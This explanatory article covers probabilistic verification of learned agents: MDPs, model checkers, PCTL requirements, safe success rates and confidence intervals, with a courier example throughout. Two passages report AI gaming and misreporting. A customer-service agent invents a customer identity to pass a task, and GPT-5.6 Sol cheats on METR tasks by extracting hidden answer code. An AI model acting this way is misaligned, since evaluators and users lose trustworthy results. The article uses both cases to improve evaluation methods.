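# Verifying Success Probabilities and Threat Reasoning in Learned Agents

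## Agents, plans, probabilities and threats: the basic concepts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. A learned agent gets its behavior from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include a neural network that steers a drone and a language model that books travel by calling other programs. Such agents work in settings where the same action can have different results, so nobody can promise that a given course of action will succeed. Engineers can try to establish the probability that the agent will finish its task and the probability that it will cause harm along the way. This work is called verification, and it can use mathematical analysis or controlled trials. It also covers how the agent responds when something or someone stands in its way.

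Most of the concepts come from two older fields, formal verification and AI planning. Formal verification means proving properties of programs and circuits, and AI planning is the study of programs that work out courses of action. Researchers in both fields began with systems whose behaviour they could predict exactly and added probabilities later.

### Policies, plans and Markov decision processes

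A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In a learned agent, this rule is often a neural network that takes a description of the situation as input and returns an action. A plan is a course of action that the agent commits to for a particular goal. It can be a fixed sequence of steps or include branches and retries.

The probability that a policy or plan succeeds depends on the world, so the verifier needs a model of the world. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, motivates the use of MDPs by citing noisy sensors, imperfect actuators and surroundings that change in ways nobody can model exactly. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, define an MDP as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function P. For each state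 s and each action a available there, P assigns a probability P(s′ | s, a) to every possible next state s′, and these probabilities sum to 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

As a small example, a courier agent carries a fragile parcel. It begins in the state "start" and chooses between a short route and a long route. The long route leads through a corridor where a rival may interfere.

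| From | Action or circumstance | To delivered | To damaged | To start | To corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | short route | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| start | long route | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| corridor | no interference | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| corridor | rival interferes | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

The states "delivered" and "damaged" are final, meaning that a run that enters one of them stays there. A policy must keep the probability of damage over the whole run to at most 0.08. We cannot tell from a single row whether a policy meets this requirement, because a courier that returns to start or stays in the corridor faces the same risks again.

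A memoryless policy, such as "always take the short route", depends only on the current state. The policy "take the short route once and, if that leads back to start, switch to the long one" is not memoryless, because the courier acts differently on two visits to the same state. It needs either memory or a model in which the state includes the number of attempts so far. A policy is deterministic if it gives the same action every time in the same state, and stochastic if it draws the action at random with fixed probabilities.

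Once a policy has fixed every choice, the MDP has no decisions left in it. What remains is the induced Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities and nothing to choose. For a deterministic policy one deletes the rows for the actions that the policy never takes. For a stochastic policy π one takes a weighted sum:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

So a courier that tosses a fair coin at start moves to delivered with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to damaged with 0.05, to the corridor with 0.45, and back to start with 0.1. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applies the same formula to trained neural networks. In its introductory example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a neighbouring position with probability 0.2, so the chain moves to that position with probability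 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

### What a model checker computes

The success probability of a policy is the probability that a run reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state. The failure probability is the probability that a run enters an unsafe state. The two need not add up to 1. A run can continue forever without doing either, and if runs don't end at the goal, a run can reach it and later enter an unsafe state, which counts towards both probabilities. Badings and colleagues write the success condition as ¬B U T, a "reach-avoid" objective that requires the run to stay out of the bad states B until it reaches the target states T.

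A probabilistic model checker, such as the widely used PRISM or Storm, is a program that computes the probability of such a condition from a model. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, a conference talk (Parker, 2025), describes the procedure. The user supplies a model and a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, the talk's requirement "trigger → P≥0.999 [F≤2 deploy]" means that after a trigger, the device must deploy within two time units with probability at least 0.999. The courier's requirement is P≤0.08 [F damaged], where F stands for "eventually". The program returns a verdict or a number. If the model still contains choices, it can also return a policy that achieves the best number.

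A tester runs the agent many times and counts the outcomes. If one run in a thousand ends in harm, the chance that 1,000 test runs all go well is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A model checker instead covers every state the policy can reach and calculates the probability over all possible runs, including runs of unlimited length. Parker describes the method's strength as analysis that is both exhaustive and numeric. In one of his cases, researchers used PRISM to study how two Bluetooth devices discover each other, starting from 17,179,869,184 initial configurations, and the results exposed flaws in a simpler mathematical analysis.

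Gross and Spieker's use of Storm to check game-playing policies shows why this is useful. In a simplified version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, Storm returned 0.7 as the probability that the trained policy gets the chicken across. When they left the choice of actions open, it returned 1.0. Some other policy therefore always succeeds, and the shortfall of 0.3 comes from the trained policy rather than the traffic. In their climbing game, the probability of an eventual collision was 0 when they kept only the action that the policy made most probable in each state, but 1 when they kept every action with a probability above zero. This is probably because even a rarely chosen action eventually comes up in an unlimited run, though a short series of tests could easily miss it.

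Model checking requires a model of the building, unlike testing the real agent there. A model checker's answer holds for the model, and Parker cautions that one must assume the model is accurate. The method of Gross and Spieker also requires discrete states and actions, and a memoryless policy. A language model that picks its next step from a growing transcript fits only if the modeller includes the transcript in the state, which makes the number of states enormous.

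### Three sources of uncertainty

An ordinary MDP represents randomness in outcomes, known as aleatoric uncertainty. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that repeatedly accelerates with the same force but does not always reach the same speed, because of effects too complicated to determine. More data would help an engineer estimate the spread of speeds, but would not eliminate it.

Model uncertainty, usually called epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance of the true probabilities or of the facts behind them. For example, an engineer may know only that a car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. The car has one definite mass, which better scales could determine. Badings and colleagues see no justification for treating the mass as random when nothing is known about which values are likelier, though they grant that a Bayesian who has such likelihoods can include them in an ordinary probabilistic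 model.

The distinction matters for any plan that relies on retries, even though both kinds can end up as a number between 0 and 1. Parker contrasts a fair coin with a coin that always lands the same way, though nobody yet knows which way. One might bet the same way on either coin for a single toss, but one should not for two tosses, because the fair coin gives two heads a quarter of the time and the other coin gives two heads either always or never. Similarly, trying again helps if the courier comes back to start because of independent accidents, but not if it comes back because somebody has locked a gate.

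Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the need for exactly known probabilities a restrictive assumption, and survey models that replace each distribution with a set of possible ones. In practice, the 0.1 in a table like the courier's will usually be an estimate. Badings and colleagues point out that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

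Under partial observation, an agent sees only signals of the true state. Badings and colleagues reasonably class measurement noise as aleatoric, but partial observation needs separate treatment because it changes the information a policy can use. Since the agent can't observe the state directly, it has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revise that belief after each signal. This situation is modeled as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which is far harder to solve than an MDP. For reaching a goal in an MDP, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows only as a power of the model's size. For POMDPs the same problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

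A robot that handles widgets shows how the revision of a belief works. It comes from Draper, Hanks and Weld (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, a paper written in 1994 whose online copy dates from 2013. The robot has to paint a widget, process it and notify a supervisor. Processing means shipping a sound widget or rejecting a flawed one. At the outset the robot's belief is 0.3 that the widget is both flawed and blemished, and 0.7 that it is neither. No sensor detects the flaw directly, but one sensor reports a blemish nine times out of ten when there is one, and never when there is none. After the report "ok", Bayes' rule gives

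P(blemished | ok) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.041

and the report "bad" raises the belief to 1. The order of the steps matters as well. Paint removes a blemish and leaves the flaw, so an inspection after painting carries no information about whether to ship.

### How one step came to threaten another

Suppose the robot skips the inspection and just paints, ships and notifies. The plan works if the widget is sound, which has probability 0.7, and the paint takes, which has probability 0.95. Draper and colleagues therefore compute a success probability of 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. A second coat raises the paint factor to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 and the total to about 0.698. More coats can't raise the total above 0.7, because painting a flawed widget doesn't remove the flaw.

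These calculations assume that each coat fails independently of the others. Draper and colleagues state this assumption and say that an influence outside the model, such as humid weather, is included in the single probability of paint failure. But if humidity spoils the first coat, it will probably also spoil a second coat an hour later, so repainting helps less than calculated.

Inspection helps much more. The better plan is to inspect, paint, ship on "ok" or reject on "bad", and then notify. It fails only if the paint fails or the sensor misses a blemish, and a missed blemish has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The plan therefore succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, above the threshold of 0.8 that Draper and colleagues set. Their program stops at any plan that meets the threshold instead of looking for the best one. Often no best plan exists, because repeating an unreliable step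 once more always slightly raises the probability of success.

To build such plans, the program has to keep the steps from interfering with one another, a problem that planning research in the 1990s described in terms of threats. A causal link records that one step makes a condition true for a later step. A threat to that link is any step that could fall between the two and make the condition false. For instance, painting works only on a widget that the robot has not yet processed, and shipping processes it. Shipping therefore threatens a condition that painting needs, and the program removes the threat by putting the paint step first. Painting threatens inspection in the same way, so the program puts inspection before painting. Shipping and rejecting threaten each other in either order, so the program makes each step conditional on a different sensor report to ensure that the robot never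 carries out both.

The technique was already familiar by then. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblatt had turned the procedure of Tate's earlier planner, NONLIN, into a simple algorithm. They proved that its plans are correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. The causal-link planners of the decade built on this algorithm.

### Hazards, attackers and declared threats

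Threats to a causal link come from the agent's own steps, but most of what can defeat a plan comes from outside. *Planning with External Events* (Blythe, 2013), another 1994 paper with a later online date, adds such events to the calculation. Its planner has to move a package from Pittsburgh to Seattle by taxi and aeroplane. The package gets lost with probability 0.1 during each hour it lies unprotected at an airport. The Seattle taxi, which the plan needs after six hours, moves between two places with probability 0.2 each hour. It will be in the wrong place if it has moved an odd number of times, which has probability (1 − 0.6⁶)/2, or about 0.477, as Blythe reports. The planner can add a branch for the bad case, remove the conditions that make the event possible (it puts the package in a locker), or shorten the time at risk.

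Events of this sort are hazards, which can defeat a plan without anyone intending them, whereas an attacker intends harm. Security vocabulary tends to call both threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system. Its entry for *threat source* covers both deliberate exploitation and accidental triggering of a weakness.

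That breadth is useful for listing things to worry about, but it is a mistake to treat all threats alike when computing a probability. Suppose interference in the courier's corridor came from roadworks that are active half the time, independently at each step. One could then average the two corridor rows and get delivered 0.6, damaged 0.075 and stay 0.325. That average isn't justified for a rival who watches the courier and chooses when to interfere, because the frequency of interference may change as soon as the courier's policy does. An attacker should be modelled as a second player in a game.

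A declared threat is a conditional announcement, such as "If you enter the corridor, I will interfere." In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) treats threats and promises as conditional strategic moves that serve either deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, or compellence, which aims to make someone act. Their effect depends on whether the other side believes them. Slantchev discusses how a party can make them credible by reducing its own freedom of action, changing its future payoffs or manipulating risk. He rejects the common argument that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt the opponent more than the party that made it.

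The rival's announcement can change the probability that the last row of the courier's table applies, but not the numbers in the table. The size of that change depends on what the rival would gain or lose by interfering once the courier is in the corridor. A courier agent that believes every announcement will give up the corridor to anyone who makes one, while an agent that ignores all announcements will sometimes enter relying on the 0.05 figure when the 0.10 figure applies.

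## Stating what counts as success, as harm and as a threat

Before anyone can check "deliver the parcel safely" against a model, someone has to turn the phrase into a condition that each run of the courier either meets or breaks, and then set how often runs must meet it. This takes six decisions.

| Part of the requirement | The courier's version |
| --- | --- |
| Start states | start, with the parcel intact |
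| Goal states | delivered |
| Unsafe states | damaged |
| Deadline | none for the delivery, two steps for the corridor (see below) |
| Permitted probability | success at least 0.9, damage at most 0.08 |
| Choices left open | the courier picks the route, the rival decides whether to interfere |

Both probability limits are needed. A courier that delivers with probability 0.9 could damage the parcel in the other 10% of runs, which would exceed the limit of 0.08. A courier that never sets out would meet the damage limit but fail the delivery requirement.

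If there are several start states, the engineer must also decide whether the limit applies to each of them or to their average. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.99 from nine start states and 0.3 from the tenth averages 0.921, so it meets a limit of 0.9 on average but falls far short of it from the tenth state.

Runs that end without success or harm need a label too, or they won't be counted. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes how to turn a text-generating network into a Markov chain with four final states: success, invalid, truncated and low probability. The probabilities of ending in each state always add up to 1. A further label divides the successes, since a network that writes chemical formulas can finish a string normally without describing a valid molecule.

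### The requirement as a formula

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, is a temporal logic with probabilities. The courier's damage limit, P≤0.08 [ F damaged ], is already written in it. In the same notation, "deliver undamaged with probability at least 0.9" becomes

P≥0.9 [ ¬damaged U delivered ]

- P is the probability, over all runs from the current state, of the condition in the brackets.
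- ≥0.9 is the bound on that probability.
- "damaged" and "delivered" are labels, each of them true in some states and false in the others.
- ¬ means "not".
- U means "until": the run must reach a delivered state at some step, and "damaged" must be false at every step before it.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives the general form as P⋈p [φ], where ⋈ is a comparison such as ≥ or ≤, p is a number and φ is a condition on runs. φ can also describe bad runs. For example, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, mention the rule that authentication must precede data access. If at most one run in a hundred may break this rule, the requirement is P≤0.01 [ ¬authenticated U data_accessed ].

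A PCTL formula is itself true or false in each state, so one formula can contain another. This matters for rules of the form "if A happens, then B must follow". Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added probabilities to FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in restricted English, and they had to decide where in the sentence the probability belongs. Their running example is an aircraft component that, in automatic take-off mode, must detect an incursion at the next time point with probability above 0.99. Putting the probability in front of the whole sentence would give roughly

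P>0.99 [ G (incursion → X detected) ]

where G means "at every step" and X "at the next step". Suppose an incursion occurs on one take-off in 200 and the detector never works. The formula still holds, because 99.5% of take-offs have no incursion. Mavridou and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction. They attach the probability to the response instead, so that the limit applies whenever there is an incursion to detect.

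A model with open choices has no single probability to compare with the bound. PCTL requires the bound to hold whatever choices are made, which suits choices that belong to an opponent. For the agent's own choices, a designer usually wants to know whether some policy meets the bound. In PRISM, Pmin=? computes the smallest probability and Pmax=? the largest, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Against the rival, the courier's engineer needs the smallest probability of delivery and the largest probability of damage. If the courier's policy is already trained, it determines the route, and only the rival's choices remain open.

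### Turning a deadline into a countdown

PCTL can limit the time for a single event. P≥0.9 [ ¬damaged U≤5 delivered ] gives the courier five steps from the current state. But many timed rules start their clock in the middle of a run, for example "respond within K steps of an alarm", and PCTL has no direct way to write the probability that a whole run obeys such a rule. The modeller can get around this by adding a countdown to the state:

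1. The countdown is off at first, and an alarm sets it to K.
2. Every later step lowers it by one, unless the agent responds at that step, which switches it off.
3. If it reaches 0, the run enters a final state with the label "late".

The rule is now P≤p [ F late ], a plain question of whether a run ever reaches a certain state.

Suppose the courier must leave the corridor within two steps of entering it, and the probability that it is late must be at most 0.12. Entering the corridor sets the countdown to 2. Without interference, the courier stays there with probability 0.25 at each step, so it is late with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The probability is the same for the whole run on the long route, because the courier enters the corridor exactly once.

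If a second alarm sounds before the response to the first, one countdown is still enough as long as a single response answers both, because the older deadline comes first. If every alarm needs its own response, the model needs a countdown for each open alarm, and each one multiplies the number of states. Long deadlines also make the model larger. A one-hour deadline at ten steps a second needs a countdown from 36,000, which can multiply the number of states by about that much. The countdown also lets the policy react to the time left, which can change the best route.

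The countdown measures steps, which can vary in duration. When a language model calls tools, one step may take a second or an hour, so a deadline in minutes requires a verification model that includes how long each call takes.

### Which threats get a probability

To list the threats, an engineer can go through the rows of the model and ask, for each number, what could change it and whether anyone would want to. The unsafe states are worth a second pass in the other direction, from the harm back to everything that could lead to it. The courier's list might look like this:

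| Threat | Treatment in the model |
| --- | --- |
| The parcel slips on the stairs | a probability, from records of past deliveries |
| A gate may be locked, and nobody has looked | two cases, always locked and never locked, with the worse one counting |
| The rival may interfere | a free choice for the rival, with the worst choice counting |
| The rival announces that it will interfere | a signal to the courier, which changes no number in the table |

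A threat should get a probability only if its frequency doesn't depend on the agent's policy and someone has data on that frequency. The first condition rules out the rival. When the frequency is stable but poorly known, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

The choice of treatment can decide whether the corridor passes. If the roadworks from the earlier example replace the rival, the courier stays in the corridor with probability 0.325 per step and is late with probability 0.325², or about 0.106, which is within the limit of 0.12. If a rival chooses when to interfere, the worst case is interference at both steps. The courier is then late with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the corridor fails.

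The requirement has to state what the attacker can do. Assuming the worst case for everything would let the rival smash the parcel, and no route would pass. In the courier's model, the rival can only switch between two rows of the table, so any guarantee holds only against a rival with that one power.

The list should include the agent's own shortcuts. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. One simulated shop customer didn't want to reveal personal details. The agent, running on GPT-OSS-20B, made up a customer named John Doe with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted these details, and the agent received full marks for the task.

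### The safe success rate

The benchmark in that experiment, τ-bench, counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the right state. Sah and colleagues added a second mark for each run, equal to 1 if the agent broke a safety rule at any point. They looked for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and using invented identifiers. Over n runs they computed

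success rate = (1/n) Σ Reward_i

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Reward_i × (1 − Violation_i)

The difference between the two is the unsafe success rate. If runs end at the goal, the safe success rate estimates the success probability defined for the courier, since both count only runs that reach the goal without harm on the way.

Separate scores for success and safety can't replace a joint score, because they don't show how often an agent achieves both in the same run. An agent that succeeds in 70 of 100 runs and stays safe in 70 may have done both in as many as 70 runs or as few as 40.

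In the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B without any safety checks succeeded in 21.2% of runs, and the smaller GLM-4-9B in 4.9%. Their safe success rates were 0.0% and 2.6%, which reverses the order. With 345 runs per model, 2.6% is only about nine runs, so I would not rely on the reversal. GPT-OSS-20B's drop from about 73 successes to no safe successes is much harder to attribute to chance.

These numbers depend on what counts as a violation. Sah and colleagues found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. An engineer who blamed the shop's system for accepting those identifiers, rather than the model for inventing them, would get a very different rate. A script with explicit rules assigned the labels, but the second check on them was weak because it came from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.

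### One model with three scores

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the definition of success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not the time the model itself runs.

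GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
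| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Each way of scoring cheating corresponds to a different requirement. Counting cheating as failure estimates the probability of ¬cheated U solved, with cheating as an unsafe state. Counting it as success estimates the probability of F solved. Leaving it out estimates how often the model solves a task given that it doesn't cheat. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40, its score is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 60% when it counts as success and 50% (40 of 80) when it is left out.

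Leaving out runs with cheating can bias the result, because a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The first treatment is right for an agent that someone intends to deploy, because its owner wants to know how often it will do the job within the rules.

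### Letting a language model write the formula

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requirements from ordinary English. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, count a translation as correct only if exactly the same runs satisfy it as satisfy the intended formula. A translation can be syntactically valid and still fail this test. For example, P≥0.9 [ F delivered ] is a valid formula, but it mistranslates a requirement to deliver a parcel intact if the model allows a courier to hand over a broken one.

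Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making language model agents safe, and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), the source of these figures, tests how well models translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a standard language for such tasks. It converts each translation and a reference into graphs and checks whether the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the task in the original text. The 34.2% came from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, after training on data like the benchmark's.

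This is weak evidence for a general claim about safety requirements. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting tiles, with no probabilities or safety rules. The models date from 2024. Many of the errors also came from adding object types that the given version of the task did not have, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions.

Newer models do better, at least on simple material. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 one worked example and asked them to write a state-transition model and a formula of the form F goal for each of a set of English plans from the PlanBench benchmark. NuSMV, a model checker for systems without probabilities, then checked whether each plan was valid. The verdict was right in 95.89% of cases with GPT-5 and 52.06% with GPT-4o.

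Those percentages leave out the cases in which NuSMV could not read what the model had written, 6.87% for GPT-5 and 34.61% for GPT-4o. Counting those cases as errors lowers GPT-5 to about 89% and GPT-4o to about 34%. GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans itself, with 99.59% correct and no unreadable cases. Ramani and colleagues also saw translations pass verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation was correct. They do not state how many plans they tested.

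Requirements that involve an opponent are harder to translate. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests translation into a logic for what an agent can bring about in the presence of others, and reports 69.4% accuracy for GPT-5.4 without examples. Only 21.3% of the model's answers matched the reference word for word, so a plain text comparison would have missed most of the correct ones. Accuracy is also low when the translator must link the words of a requirement to the right signals in a particular system. On the benchmark in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which requires this, GPT-4o got 8.3% right without examples and 14.7% with five, and the best system reached 27.8%.

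Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, are more optimistic. They ran six recent models on 15 requirements from real software documents, judged all 450 formulas by hand, and concluded that general-purpose models are becoming usable as assistants. Under one of their measures, pass@k, it counts as a success if any of k attempts is correct. A correct attempt helps only a user who can recognise it, so they also had the models explain each formula in plain language.

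Another approach restricts what the translator can produce. Schön and colleagues replace free text generation with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. Every output is then a valid formula, though it can still be the wrong one. FRET also restricts the input, and it is the only one of these tools built for probabilities. Mavridou and colleagues tested its translations by generating random models, computing the expected answer for each with a separate program, and comparing that answer with PRISM's result for the translated formula.

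An engineer can do a small version of this by hand. Three runs are enough to test the courier's formula: one that returns to start and then delivers, one that returns to start forever, and one that hands over a broken parcel. Only the first run satisfies ¬damaged U delivered, whereas both the first and the third satisfy F delivered.

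## Building a model of the agent's world and its uncertainty

In the courier's table, a step in the corridor damages the parcel with probability 0.05 when there is no interference. Every result a model checker computes for the long route depends on this number, so an engineer needs a good reason to believe it. The usual ways to get a model are to write it by hand, take it from a simulator, or learn it from recorded runs.

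A handwritten model relies on an expert who knows which situations matter and how often things go wrong in each. Blythe's planner, for example, took the hourly risk of losing a package as given. Handwritten models work well when the probabilities follow from a design, such as a protocol that draws a random waiting time, but badly when they are guesses about people or buildings.

An engineer with a simulator can generate as many samples as the estimate requires. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies sampling to systems that move continuously. It samples the random disturbances to estimate how often each action leads to each state of a simplified, finite model. More samples make such a model match the simulator more closely, but they don't correct any errors in the simulator.

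Recorded runs come from the world itself. To estimate each transition probability, the engineer divides the number of times the next state followed an action in a given state by the number of times the agent took that action there. This assumes that conditions haven't changed since the runs and that the log shows the true state. The courier's log must also show whether the rival interfered. Otherwise, the counts mix two rows of the table in a proportion that depends on how often the rival chose to interfere. The log also has no data on actions that the earlier policy never took. For such an action, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) allows every probability from 0 to 1.

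Often an engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the grey-box setting. An engineer who doesn't know which transitions are possible can't answer questions about unlimited runs from data alone. If someone tosses a coin forever, the probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and any finite series of tails is consistent with both. One solution is to assume a minimum value for every nonzero transition probability.

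An engineer who only wants the success rate of one finished policy can count successes over complete runs instead of building a model. A model is more useful when the policy may still change, because it can also be used to evaluate policies that nobody has run.

### Testing whether the state contains enough

However the engineer gets the model, the Markov assumption has to hold, which means the state "corridor" must contain everything that affects what happens next. If somebody locks a gate there on some days, the assumption fails, because a courier that has already waited once is more likely to wait again.

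An engineer can test the model by learning its probabilities from some of the recorded runs and comparing its predictions with the others. Splitting the data by run or by day is best, since steps from the same run share hidden conditions.

The engineer also needs to compare sequences of steps, because a model can match single-step frequencies and still get sequences wrong. Suppose the courier stays in the corridor in 25% of its steps, both in the learning data and in the held-out runs. The model then predicts that the courier will stay four or more times in a row on about 4 in 1,000 visits (0.25⁴). If the engineer finds 29 in 1,000, something is missing from the state.

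Grouping the steps by what came before can show what the model is missing. The engineer might find that a courier that has just arrived stays with probability 0.133, while one that has already stayed does so again with probability 0.6. The probability of staying four times in a row is then 0.133 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.029, or 29 visits in 1,000, and couriers still stay on 25% of all steps. The engineer can then split the corridor into two states, "just arrived" and "waiting". This raises the probability of missing the two-step deadline from 0.0625 to 0.133 × 0.6 = 0.08, still within the limit of 0.12.

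Every such split leaves fewer observations per state. Of 200 corridor steps, about 150 would belong to "just arrived" and only 50 to "waiting". The test also finds only the kinds of memory that someone thinks to look for. This is a serious limitation for a language model agent, whose next step can depend on anything in a long transcript. If all the runs come from the same month, holding some of them out won't reveal that the building has changed since.

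### From counts to an interval

Suppose the log contains 200 corridor steps without interference, and the courier damaged the parcel in 10 of them. The estimated probability of damage is 10/200 = 0.05, but another 200 steps might have produced 6 damages or 15. Earlier work on perception components put estimated detection rates into the model as if they were the true ones. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) objects to this for the same reason, and replaces each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934 that is now a common choice for this purpose.

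The interval contains every value of the unknown probability that the data do not make too surprising. For 95% confidence, the upper end is the value at which 10 or fewer damages in 200 steps would have a probability of just 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which 10 or more would have a probability of 2.5%. In general, for k events in n trials and an error rate α,

lower end = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

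upper end = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

where BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function, which most statistics libraries include. If k = 0 the lower end is 0, and if k = n the upper end is 1. For the courier the result is about 0.024 to 0.090.

The 95% means that if many engineers each recorded 200 independent steps and computed the interval, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Some popular alternatives don't guarantee this. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects the Wilson interval because it can fall short of its stated confidence in small samples, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1, which matter most for rare harms.

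The requirement limits damage over the whole run, so the engineer has to convert. Let d be the probability of damage in one corridor step, and keep the probability of staying at 0.25 for now. A courier in the corridor damages the parcel either in this step or after staying, so the total x satisfies x = d + 0.25x, which gives

x = d / 0.75

Every courier on the long route eventually reaches the corridor, so x is also the probability of damage for the route. The estimate d = 0.05 gives x = 0.067, which is below the limit of 0.08. The lower end of the interval gives 0.032 and the upper end gives 0.12, so we can't tell from these 200 steps whether the requirement holds.

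To establish it, the upper end must be at most 0.06, because 0.06 / 0.75 = 0.08. If the observed rate stays at 5%, the interval may extend only 0.01 above it. By the normal approximation,

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,800

corridor steps. The Clopper-Pearson interval itself needs about 2,200, because it uses the wider spread of results to be expected at a true rate of 0.06. Most of this effort is due to the narrow margin. If the courier had never damaged a parcel, 60 steps would have been enough.

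The width of the intervals depends heavily on the method used to compute them. Parker explains how intervals are learned using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of ±√(ln(2/α) / (2n)) for every observed rate. For 200 steps the margin is 0.096, so the upper end for d is 0.146 and the bound on damage for the route is 0.195. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 steps. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compared such methods and found that Clopper-Pearson gives the narrowest intervals for probabilities near 0 or 1. Better intervals, combined with improvements that exploit the structure of the model, reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

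These calculations assume that the engineer fixed the number of steps in advance. If the engineer instead computes the interval after every hundred steps and stops as soon as the upper end drops to 0.06, the final interval no longer has 95% confidence, because each extra check makes it more likely that a favourable result will occur by chance. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work that alternates between sampling and checking, and argue that it invalidates the proofs.

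A simple correction is to divide the 5% error among the looks, such as 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so the engineer can stop at any time. With these intervals and a more efficient way of combining sampling and checking, their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

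### Letting the worst values apply

So far only d was unknown. When several probabilities are unknown, the engineer wants all the intervals to contain the true values at once. The standard solution is to divide the permitted error equally among the transitions, as *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) does. The corridor row has three transitions, so each interval may be wrong with probability 5%/3, or about 1.67%, which makes it wider.

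| From the corridor to | Count in 200 steps | Interval | Worst case for damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| damaged | 10 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| corridor | 50 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.28 |
| delivered | 140 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.62 |

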